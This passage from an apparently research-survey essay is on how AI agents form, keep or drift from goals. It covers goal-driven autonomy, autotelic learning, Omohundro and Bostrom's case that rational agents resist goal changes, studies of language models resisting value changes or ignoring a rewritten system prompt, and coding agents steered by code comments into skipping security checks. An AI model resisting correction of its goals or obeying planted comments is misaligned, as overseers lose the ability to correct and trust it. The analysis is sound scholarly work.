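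The best case for letting an agent adopt new final goals is that its existing goal can outlast its purpose, though this applies only in some circumstances. If the robot has a record that the insulin was for a particular patient, it can treat the delivery as a subgoal and drop it when she leaves. If bringing insulin to bed 12 is its final goal, it will keep doing so after she leaves, and its principal has to replace the goal. The photographer's program has no principal left to do that. If people stopped buying pictures altogether, the program could shut down or look for something else to do. Only the second option requires a new final goal, and it is hard to see who would need the program to find one.

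## How can an agent generate new goals?

The photographer's program would need a new final goal to find other work, and it has no way to produce one. Researchers in the field of *goal reasoning* build programs that do form goals while they run. In one of the field's standard designs, this process starts when the program detects something it did not expect.

### Goals that begin with a surprise

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced this design together with an agent called ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. ARTUE commands vessels in a simulator that the US Navy uses for training. Its planner produces a list of actions and also a list of what the agent should observe after each one. Suppose a ship is carrying cargo to port. *Goal-driven autonomy* then runs as a loop:

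1. Detect a discrepancy. The plan assumed an ordinary voyage, but the ship observes something else, such as a falling barometer and rising waves.
2. Explain it. The agent infers that a storm is approaching.
3. Form a goal. It adds the goal that the ship be in shelter.
4. Rank the goals. It puts shelter above the cargo and gives that goal to the planner.

In ARTUE, a human expert writes the rules for the last two steps, including a number for how important each goal is. If no rule covers a situation, ARTUE can't form a sensible goal. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) addresses this with T-ARTUE, a version that learns the rules by asking an expert. When T-ARTUE is unsure, it shows the expert the situation and the kinds of goal its planner accepts, and the expert picks one. T-ARTUE stores the situation with the chosen goal, and later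 retrieves the stored case most similar to what it observes.

Similarity is hard to judge because a stored situation contains 40 to 70 facts, of which usually only one to five matter. For example, if a helicopter was at a certain position during the first storm, T-ARTUE may treat that position as a reason to seek shelter until the expert points out that only the signs of a storm are relevant.

Powell and colleagues compared T-ARTUE with ARTUE, which used rules written by experts. They gave T-ARTUE 30 training trials in each of two scenarios, with a program playing the expert, and repeated the test ten times. In a hunt for submarines, T-ARTUE reached 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 trials and stayed there. In a scenario with a storm, an iceberg and a sinking ship, it needed 15 trials to reach that level. It asked an average of about 27 questions in the submarine hunt and about 11 in the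 other scenario. When the expert never criticised its choices after a trial, an early mistake could persist and sometimes led to catastrophic failure.

So an agent can learn quickly *when* to adopt a goal, but T-ARTUE could only reuse goals the expert had supplied. The goal of sheltering was new to the voyage, but the people who built the planner already knew of it.

A program for the strategy game StarCraft, described in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010), has the same limit. Weber and colleagues gave it five kinds of discrepancy to look for, seven possible explanations and four kinds of goal: follow a strategy, expand, attack or retreat. It won 73% of 300 games against the game's built-in opponent and 37% of 100 games against people. They didn't compare it with a version that lacked the goal-driven parts, so we can't tell from the win rates how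 much those parts contributed.

### One goal that does the work of many

Molineaux and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and reported that each component of ARTUE was necessary to its performance. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, reply that this is weak evidence, because a component that one design needs may be unnecessary in another. They argue that a good enough planner needs no separate component for choosing goals.

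Their own agent is a Navy ship that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines on a small grid. Its one goal is to minimise its total penalty, which is 1 for moving, 10 for being hit, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for losing a cargo ship. Before each move, the agent generates 30 possible placements of the submarines, plans five steps ahead for each, and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

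Suppose a submarine would hit a cargo ship in 6 of the 30 imagined worlds unless the Navy ship moved to guard it. Staying put has an expected loss of 6/30 × 20 = 4, while moving has a loss of 1, so the Navy ship moves. If the submarine later appeared in only one of the 30 worlds, the expected loss from staying put would be about 0.67, and the Navy ship would stay. An observer would say that the Navy ship had adopted the goal of guarding the cargo ship and then dropped it.

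Over 200 random worlds, this agent did better than both a ship that patrolled a fixed rectangle and one that also rushed to defend cargo ships under attack. Only a comparison agent that could see every submarine did better. The agent also began to patrol, though nobody had programmed it to, which shows that behaviour that looks like forming goals can come from a single fixed goal. The experiment doesn't establish that planning alone is the better method, because McKenney and Ruml didn't run their agent against ARTUE and the grid had just 49 squares.

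Goal reasoning has since moved somewhat closer to planning. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes how an agent can use a single planning formalism to form goals, refine them and revise them after unexpected events. The agent derives new goals by breaking down higher-level objectives, which someone still has to provide.

### Agents that set themselves exercises

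An unexpected event can force a new goal on an agent, as when a ship meets a storm. A robot with nothing to do has no such event to respond to, but it could use the time to learn. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", to describe agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

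A goal here consists of a description of what to achieve and a test of whether the agent has achieved it. For example, the description might be "be on the charging dock", and the test might be whether current is flowing into the battery. Without a test, the agent couldn't reward itself for succeeding and would have nothing to learn from.

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent as having a rule for drawing a goal at the start of each training episode, a policy for pursuing that goal, and a reward function that tests whether the agent has reached it. Agents that train together may have to coordinate which goals they draw, since two robots can't practise moving a bed if one of them has chosen to practise docking.

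The rule for drawing goals matters most. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, want an agent to progress from easier goals to harder ones and to ignore those that are random or impossible. One way to get this is to favour goals on which the agent is improving. *Learning progress* on a goal *g* is the change in competence over a recent window:

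LP(*g*) = |*C*_recent(*g*) − *C*_earlier(*g*)|

Here *C*_recent is the share of successes in, say, the latest 20 attempts, and *C*_earlier is the share in the 20 before those.

Suppose a delivery robot has three goals to practise at night. Four times out of five, it picks a goal with probability proportional to its learning progress on that goal. The rest of the time, it picks one of the three with equal probability, so it never abandons any goal completely.

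| Goal | Earlier successes | Recent successes | Learning progress | Chance of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park on the charging dock | 95% | 95% | 0 | 7% |
| Get through the kitchen's swing door without a jolt | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 75% |
| Find the lift waiting on the ground floor | 50% | 45% | 0.05 | 18% |

For the swing door, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.30/0.35 + 0.2/3, or about 0.75. The robot spends most of the night on the door. Once it gets through every time, its progress falls to zero and it moves on. Climbing the stairs would also score zero, because a robot on wheels fails at it every time. The absolute-value bars in the formula turn a decline into a positive number, so if a worn wheel cut the robot's success at docking from 95% to 70%, docking would score 0.25 and the robot would go back to practising it.

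The lift is a problem because whether it is waiting depends on who used it last, so the robot has nothing to learn. With a true success rate of 50%, two batches of 20 attempts will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance alone, so on many nights the lift will look more promising than it did in the table. Batches of 200 attempts would cut the typical difference to 5 points, but the robot would take much longer to notice real progress.

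Robots have used this method outside simulations. *Machine Autonomy* (Ezenkwu and Starkey, 2019) mentions one that learned to handle objects on a baby's play mat by seeking whatever maximised its learning progress.

### Asking a language model for goals

The robot in the table chose among three goals from a list somebody had written. A designer can make the list much longer by defining goals by a few variables, such as the robot's position, but then all its goals will be about positions. In *Language and Experience* (2025), for instance, a game-playing model proposes its own subgoals, each a collision it could cause between two objects. The model scores each candidate by adding a value for exploration to a value for exploitation. Reaching the chosen subgoal adds at most 1 to a plan's score, while winning the game adds 100 and losing subtracts 100, so the model's own subgoals will almost never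 outweigh the goal it was given.

Ordinary language has no such limit on subject matter. A program could give a language model a description of the hospital, what the robot can do and what it has already mastered, and prompt it for a new goal. The model might propose goals that no designer had to foresee, such as learning which doors stick in wet weather or which nurses prefer a quiet arrival at night.

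Coming up with a test is harder than coming up with a goal. For the doors, the program can compare the robot's predictions with what happens on the next rainy day. But if the model suggests making the night shift calmer, someone has to decide what to measure. A second language model could judge the results, but the robot would then be learning to satisfy the judge and might do so without making the shift calmer, much as the coding agents produced a lookup table that passed for a compiler.

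In 2026, models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that they are still weak at proposing good goals. Designing a good evaluation resembles proposing a good goal because both involve a task with a test of success, although METR presumably set a higher standard than a robot needs for a night's practice.

A language model may also get a new goal from a conversation, and some work on this predates such models. In *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020) imagine Fred, an artificial companion, deciding with Barney how to spend the afternoon. Fred would like to play cards or watch a film, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. They could also go out, but neither wants to. The options therefore fall into four groups, those wanted by both, by Fred alone, by Barney alone, and by neither. Since Fred can accept or reject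 each group, he has 2⁴ = 16 ways of responding. He will choose the film if he accepts only what both want, and go out if he accepts only what neither proposed. De Giacomo and Lespérance formalize this in a logic of goals, using a model from family therapy, and connect the ways of responding that go beyond both proposals with creativity. Going out is new to the conversation, though it was among the options from the start.

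These systems differ in how much they leave to the agent:

| System | Where possible goals come from | Who defines success | What selects a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUE | Goals that an expert wrote into rules | Designers | Rules and importance ratings from the expert |
| T-ARTUE | Goals the expert picked earlier | Designers | Similarity to earlier cases |
| McKenney and Ruml's ship | No explicit goals except low cost | Designers, through the costs | Lowest expected cost |
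| Robot with learning progress | A list or range set by designers | Designers | Recent change in competence |
| Robot advised by a language model | Anything the model can describe | Designers, or a model they chose | Whatever measure of interest the designers wrote into the program or prompt |

A language model can greatly enlarge the space of goals and may write some of the tests. People still choose how to measure a goal's interest, even if they do so in a sentence such as "suggest something useful and not too difficult".

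### What has changed since 2019?

Ezenkwu and Starkey reviewed the main approaches to building autonomous agents and identified four advanced marks of autonomy, which were *self-identification of goals*, self-motivation, recovering from failure unaided, and coping with unfamiliar environments without reprogramming. Of the seven systems they compared in detail, only a curiosity-driven one showed that it could identify its own goals. It got about 30% of the way through the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward except its own curiosity. Ezenkwu and Starkey attributed the general shortfall partly to "externally crafted motivation functions", meaning that engineers had decided what each system should find rewarding.

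By that standard the curious player should arguably have failed too, since engineers also programmed its curiosity. It passed because Ezenkwu and Starkey say an agent identifies a goal if it develops the skills to achieve one that its environment doesn't explicitly define. Getting through the level was the human observers' goal. The player was looking for novelty, which led it toward the exit because that is where the new scenery is in Super Mario Bros.

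Unlike those seven systems, an agent seven years later can describe a possible goal in words and start working on it without anyone having listed it. The overall assessment has changed less. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still finds current systems predominantly reactive, with behaviour driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions, and describes their ability to formulate goals as largely specific to one domain.

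Agents' inability to set their own goals is partly deliberate. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for companies that use agents in supply chains, describes five levels of autonomy. The agent only executes actions at the lowest level. At higher levels it also forms tasks, then breaks goals down, and at the top two it interprets what the goal means. People own the goal at every level, since a company that wants its warehouse stocked has no obvious use for an agent that pursues a different goal.

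Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure goal generation. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of autonomy the ability to generate goals and tasks from one's own values and a reading of the context. But it assesses autonomy through self-awareness, explainability, and behaviour related to security and trust. An agent could recognise its own uncertainty, explain its choices clearly and behave safely without ever proposing a goal, so a high score on these measures would be only indirect evidence that it can generate goals.

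### Is the rule for choosing goals a fixed goal itself?

Critics can accept that these agents pick their own targets and still deny that they have new final goals. The robot practises with the swing door until it stops making progress. On this reading, the door is a subgoal, and the final goal is learning progress, which a designer fixed. Popa's view that a machine's self-set goals serve the goals in its design leads to the same conclusion. The same reading applies to Rolf and Crook's robot, which bakes a cake because its value system always pursues the highest expected reward.

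An agent that can revise its measure of interest still needs a standard for choosing the new one. Suppose the robot can replace learning progress with some other measure if that improves its deliveries. Better deliveries are then its fixed goal. If it can revise that goal too, it needs another standard for doing so, and so on until it reaches one that it can't change.

The objection is correct about the system as a whole, but it fits some parts less well than others. An autotelic agent uses its measure of interest only to choose the goal. The policy that then acts receives the goal and its reward, but no information about learning progress. It therefore pursues the door for its own sake until the episode ends, and won't fail on purpose to show a bigger improvement later, as a policy that maximised learning progress might.

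Knowing an agent's fixed top-level rule is not enough to predict the goals it will generate under that rule. If a robot's rule is "deliver by noon", its designer can work out a good deal about where it will be at 11.55. If the rule is "practise whatever you are improving at", she can infer very little about next year's goals without knowing the building, the robot's wear and everything it will have learned by then. For someone who has to supervise the robot, this unpredictability may matter more than whether those goals count as final.

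To escape the regress, an agent would have to change its goals without a fixed standard that ranks them. For example, a robot could pick a new final goal at random every week. It would have no higher goal, but it would also have no reason for the goals it picked, and few people would call that self-government.

Another answer to the objection is to let the agent's goals and standards revise one another, with none permanently ranked above the rest. The robot might practise quiet arrivals because it values thanks, come to value quiet for its own sake, and then care less about thanks because they disturb the patients. Every standard would be open to change, though not all at once. The program would still need some fixed procedure for making the changes, but so does a human brain. If any fixed procedure counts as a final goal, then people have never had new final goals either, and the objection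 applies to them as much as to machines. The objection is stronger where the fixed part ranks outcomes, as the Navy ship's costs and the measure of learning progress do.

None of the systems in the table meets these conditions. The OpenLife agents come closer, because they can rewrite the files that guide them, including any standards in those files. But the trained language model that rewrites them stays fixed, and Zhou and Ackerman's results leave it uncertain whether such a model has a ranking of outcomes that drives its behavior. Researchers could test this by starting many copies of one agent with very different files and letting them run for months. If the copies end up with much the same goals, training has probably given the model a fixed standard.

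## Would a rational agent change its final goal?

An agent that can rewrite its own goals may still have a reason to leave them alone. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who both write about the long-term risks of AI, have defended the same view. Their reasoning, the *finality argument*, goes like this:

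1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal is itself a possible action.
3. An agent that gives up a goal stops working towards it, which lowers the chance of achieving it.
4. A rational agent therefore keeps its final goal.

Suppose a machine's final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It expects to make 100 clips if it keeps this goal, and 5 if it switches to making staples, because a few clips are already half finished. After the switch, it would judge results by the number of staples, and might rate the change a great success. But it has to decide beforehand, while it still judges results by the number of clips, so it doesn't switch.

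A rational agent may resist gaining a new goal as much as having its goal replaced. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and lists it among the subgoals he expects most advanced agents to share. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom treats it as more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. An agent whose goal is to make paper clips could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal took over its tools, but surviving with the goal of making staples instead would be nearly worthless by its current goal.

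Even if the argument is right, a rational agent should sometimes change its final goal. Self-Aware Systems mentions a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that prefers partly altered goals to destruction. Suppose the clip maker's owner intends to scrap it unless it lets her rewrite its goal so that staples count as much as clips. If it refuses, it has a 10% chance of surviving to make its 100 clips, so it expects to make 10. If it agrees, it expects to make 50. Agreeing serves the old goal better, so a rational clip maker agrees to the change. The finality argument therefore rules out only changes that the agent expects to serve its present goal worse than refusing them would.

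Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent could go further than this. Totschnig defines *full autonomy* as the capacity to decide by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be, which is close to Kant's self-legislation. An agent that decided by itself to pursue knowledge or justice would be fully autonomous, but a clip maker that gives in to a threat would not, since it is still acting for the sake of clips. Totschnig claims only that full autonomy is possible for an artificial agent, not that anyone could build such an agent today.

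### What counts as a paper clip?

One of Totschnig's objections is that an agent can only understand its goal through its understanding of the world, so the goal may shift as the agent learns. This builds on Petersen's question of whether objects count as paper clips if they look exactly like ordinary ones but nobody can use them, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more of them.

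A machine with the goal "make as many paper clips as possible" will act very differently depending on whether a clip has to be usable or only the right shape. Suppose it could make a million clips by melting down every printer and pulping every forest for fuel, or 10,000 by working normally. If the right shape is enough, the destructive plan produces a million clips that count and the ordinary plan 10,000. If a clip has to be usable, the destructive plan produces none that count, because there would be no paper left to clip.

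A defender of the finality argument can reply that the goal has stayed the same, at least nominally, and the machine has only found out what the goal meant. This is a good reply if something already determined the meaning, such as what the designer had in mind. If nothing did, the machine has to choose between two readings that fit its goal equally well, which is hard to distinguish from choosing between two goals. Either way, the reply makes the argument much less useful, because a designer who knows the wording of the goal still can't predict which plan the machine will follow.

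In a 2020 commentary responding to Totschnig from computer science, Dennis attributes part of the disagreement to the difference between goals and utility functions. Bostrom presumably imagines a machine whose utility function counts objects with certain measurable qualities, and such a machine has no reason to wonder what paper clips are for. Totschnig and Petersen mean a goal in the everyday, more abstract sense. Dennis finds it hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid about paper clips, but adds that this doesn't prove it couldn't exist. Petersen similarly concedes that if designers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a clip exactly, and if such a simple goal could drive a superintelligence, we "would still be in serious trouble".

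For more complex goals, Petersen thinks a machine would have to learn what its final goal is. It then faces the same regress as an agent that revises its rule for choosing goals. It needs a further standard to justify the change, and without one the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma", after David Hume's view that beliefs can't influence goals unless some other goal is already in place.

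Petersen's solution is *coherence*, the overall fit between an agent's beliefs and goals, any of which can be revised. A goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres long is incoherent, so the machine must revise it. A goal of making clips from a substance that doesn't exist is incoherent with the machine's beliefs. Petersen argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide such revisions but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to revise their goals in this way too. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to prefer good cheer to money. This could be described as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it involves is hardly different from choosing a new goal.

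Petersen then makes a much bolder argument. A machine that plans coherently must care about the goals of its future selves. For software that can copy itself, no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant, or one agent from another. The machine should therefore see itself as continuing its designers' project, and give weight to what they wanted clips for. Petersen extends this reasoning to everyone's goals and concludes that the machine's coherence would make it ethical.

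The step from descendants to designers is weak. A clip maker has a reason to care what its descendants want, because they will decide how many clips there are. Its designers' wishes don't give it a comparable reason, unless it already takes its goal to be whatever they intended. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone could be perfectly coherent and still aim to maximise suffering. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical.

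### A goal that no longer refers to anything

Even an exact specification of a clip relies on a theory of what clips are made of, and the agent may come to reject that theory. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment.

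Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings exist under any model. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to affect the world, and readings only stand in for the world and the agent may learn to manipulate them. The alternative is to translate the old utility function into the new model.

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. de Blanc's method looks for a pair of translations between the old and new models, one in each direction, that lose as little as possible. To assess a pair, it translates a location from the new model into the old one, predicts what a step would do there, and translates the result back. The closer the result is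 to the new model's prediction, the better. The method also makes the comparison in the other direction and checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings.

Each location in the new model then gets the utility of its counterpart in the old one. If it has several possible counterparts, it gets the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program. The last column shows the result of applying this translation to a different goal, which is to stand second from the left.

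| Location in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is second from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal goes to the right end, as expected. The other goal works out less neatly, because the middle of the corridor is now worth half as much as the target, although the old goal gave no credit for partial success. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

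The finality argument doesn't help in a crisis of this kind, because it requires an agent to compare its options by its current goal, and the agent can't apply that goal to the new model until it has chosen a translation. Designers could build in a method of translation beforehand, as de Blanc suggests. The agent's goals would then change only in ways the method allowed, though the designers might not foresee the results.

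### Seeing no point in paper clips

Totschnig's other objection is that the agent could question whether its goal is valid. In Dennis's summary, a goal gets its authority from a higher value it serves. A machine with a general understanding of the world would know that this applies to its own goal too. It could therefore ask what value a universe full of paper clips would serve and, finding none, would adopt another goal.

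But understanding a norm need not motivate anyone to follow it. An anthropologist can learn a community's dietary rules well enough to predict which meals will cause offence, and still eat what she likes. Similarly, a clip maker might be able to explain very well why the world has enough clips and still keep making them. For Totschnig's objection to succeed, the machine must also be disposed to drop goals that it finds pointless. Followers of Hume will say that this disposition is a further goal that the machine had from the start.

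The dispute is partly over what "intelligent" means. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI relies on two notions of intelligence. *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at achieving given goals, and it seems compatible with almost any goal. *General intelligence* is closer to the human kind, which includes asking whether a goal makes sense. Totschnig's machine is intelligent in the general sense, so it may well reconsider its goals. That gives little reassurance about a machine with only instrumental intelligence, which Müller and Cannon accept could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

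Dennis accepts that values matter for decisions but doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable utility function. The agent that serves humanity by taking up and dropping lesser goals would strike many people as fully autonomous, even though its highest goal never changes. Values could also be rules instead of numbers. Dennis describes an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, in which written rules based on the laws of war can block the choice of a target. This governor can't change the weapon's goal, but a similar mechanism might make a system choose a different utility function when its current one conflicts with its values.

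This leaves open who chooses the values. Totschnig expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to find its own, so its designers can't be sure what they will be. Dennis thinks designers might be able to impose values on a machine and still leave it fully autonomous. That looks doubtful by Totschnig's definition, because the designers would have set the principle by which the machine chose its goals.

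### Agents that don't maximise

The finality argument also assumes an agent that compares its options accurately and always takes the best. Dennis objects that no agent has a perfect model of reality, since such a model would have to be as complex as reality itself. So an agent might change its goal by mistake, even if it never chose an action that it believed would do so. For example, a clip-making machine might retrain itself to bend wire faster and end up with speed as its final goal. This would hardly be an exercise of autonomy, because the machine didn't decide to change its goal.

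Other changes could be deliberate. An agent with limited time may do better to accept a good enough plan than to search for the best one. Suppose the clip maker takes the first plan it finds that should yield at least 90 clips. Keeping its goal would yield 100, and adopting a mixed goal that gives a little weight to staples would yield 93. If the machine considers the mixed goal first, it will adopt that goal. A defender could answer that a careful designer would make the machine spend more time on decisions about its own goals. That seems sensible, but it is an extra design rule and doesn't follow from rationality.

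The argument may not apply to trained networks at all. Engineers train a language model by adjusting vast numbers of connections, and they don't write a utility function into it. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, so a system with unclear goals would become more like the clip maker over time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by contrast, traces values in general to mechanisms that evolved in organisms at different times and respond to different contexts, and argues that no single utility function can capture them. It also denies that AI has an organism's drive to maintain itself, but the finality argument doesn't require that drive, since a clip maker would protect its goal so that more clips get made.

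The evidence on real models is mixed. According to Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues found that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values, even when no prompt tells them to. Omohundro predicted roughly this behaviour. But Zhou and Ackerman found that models' rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on how well they worked, which is surprising if those rankings are goals worth protecting.

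### How language-model agents lose their goals

Researchers have mostly studied a simpler phenomenon called *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Arike and colleagues had four language models act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each available stock suited one goal or the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no direct instruction to change goal.

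The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt also described this as the agent's "one and only goal" and included instructions to ignore the other goal.

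Another version tested whether agents would start to treat a means as an end. The agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to reducing emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases matched its goal in all 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong ones.

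To find the cause, Arike and colleagues altered the record of the profit-seeking phase. Replacing it with a long message that repeated one token caused little drift in most cases, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Replacing the agents' own past messages with random strings caused much more drift, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift score is also limited, because an agent that responds with gibberish and buys nothing gets the maximum even though it hasn't adopted a different goal.

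Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, using ten random variations of the simulation. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when a model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal in this test. GPT-5 mini did so less reliably when the prompt didn't explicitly tell it to use the whole budget, including shares it already held, so some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions.

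### Drift or a change of mind?

An agent that makes paper clips and stops production after learning that offices no longer use paper has changed course for a reason. An agent that is given a log of another machine making staples, and continues making them, has drifted, because it has learned nothing that favours staples. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving an agent the information without the log, and the log without the information, to test whether the change depends on the information, as a reasoned change should.

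An agent can also keep a goal without reasoning about it. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Copying their own record explains this, and copying also explains why Qwen3-235B tended to take up GPT-4o mini's drift when it inherited that agent's record. An agent protecting its goal, as the finality argument predicts, would have kept pursuing profit but would not have taken up the drift. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers was much better at switching to the new goal.

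A hospital simulation in the same study comes closer to Totschnig's question about validity. The agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, even though critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at every step and the administration sent messages in favour of treating the sickest first. Most of the recent models followed the instruction. They have surely absorbed the norm that the sickest go first, so this fits the reply that an agent can understand a norm without being motivated by it. They may also have treated the patients as fictional.

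Coding agents have abandoned instructions in ways that look more like reasoned decisions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another and comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violating it in all ten runs by the ninth task. A second model that read its output judged these violations to be explicitly planned. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the agents mostly followed the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also broke rules that went against privacy more often than rules that protected it, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

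Some of the comments supposedly came from security reviewers or the legal department, so an agent that obeyed them might reasonably have thought that the company had changed its rule. But as Saebo and colleagues warn, anyone able to edit the code might equally have been manipulating the agent. Even if the agents acted on a value, their final goal needn't have changed. If training had already given GPT-5 mini a preference for security, the agent kept that preference and dropped an order that conflicted with it, much as we would expect from the finality argument. Arike and colleagues note that they tested only goals given in prompts. For a trained model, such a goal may be closer to an instruction from an employer than to anything the model pursues for its own sake.

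## Should fully autonomous machines be built?

Some researchers want to limit how much autonomy people give machines. Others argue that a machine with enough autonomy, properly understood, would be safe. The two groups are mostly talking about different machines, so their positions conflict less than they seem to.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) calls a machine truly autonomous if it acts on coherent reasons that it can itself supply. Totschnig defines full autonomy differently, as the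 capacity to decide one's own final goal.

An agent that writes and runs whatever code it needs to finish its owner's tax return could be fully autonomous under the first of these definitions but not the others. A robot that sets its own goals under a nurse's supervision would not meet Adewumi and colleagues' definition, but it would meet Totschnig's if those goals were final.

### Ceding control step by step

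Mitchell and colleagues divide AI agents into five levels, according to how much the model decides and how much people do.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which branch the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which functions the program performs |
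| Multi-step agent | What to do next, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news to identify 14 values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considers how each would fare as autonomy increases. A simple processor that makes a mistake prints a wrong answer, but a multi-step agent may build its next ten steps on the mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%.

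Some benefits also grow with autonomy. An agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful and, if it is accurate, save more time, so rising risk alone doesn't determine where developers should stop. Mitchell and colleagues have a better reason for stopping below the top level. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. A top-level agent can create and run new code, which could open a security breach that no developer foresaw or override human control altogether.

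How much this rules out depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels omits the phrase and puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top. That would include ordinary coding agents, which write and run programs, often in a closed-off part of a computer. The paper's conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to accept if these agents count as fully autonomous. It is much more plausible if only agents free of all such limits count, but then it applies to far fewer products.

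The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a very good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about robots that deliver medicines, where human orders can also be mistaken. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems and do not ask for human control of every step. They accept that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on how people are involved.

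### Its own objectives, and no one overseeing it

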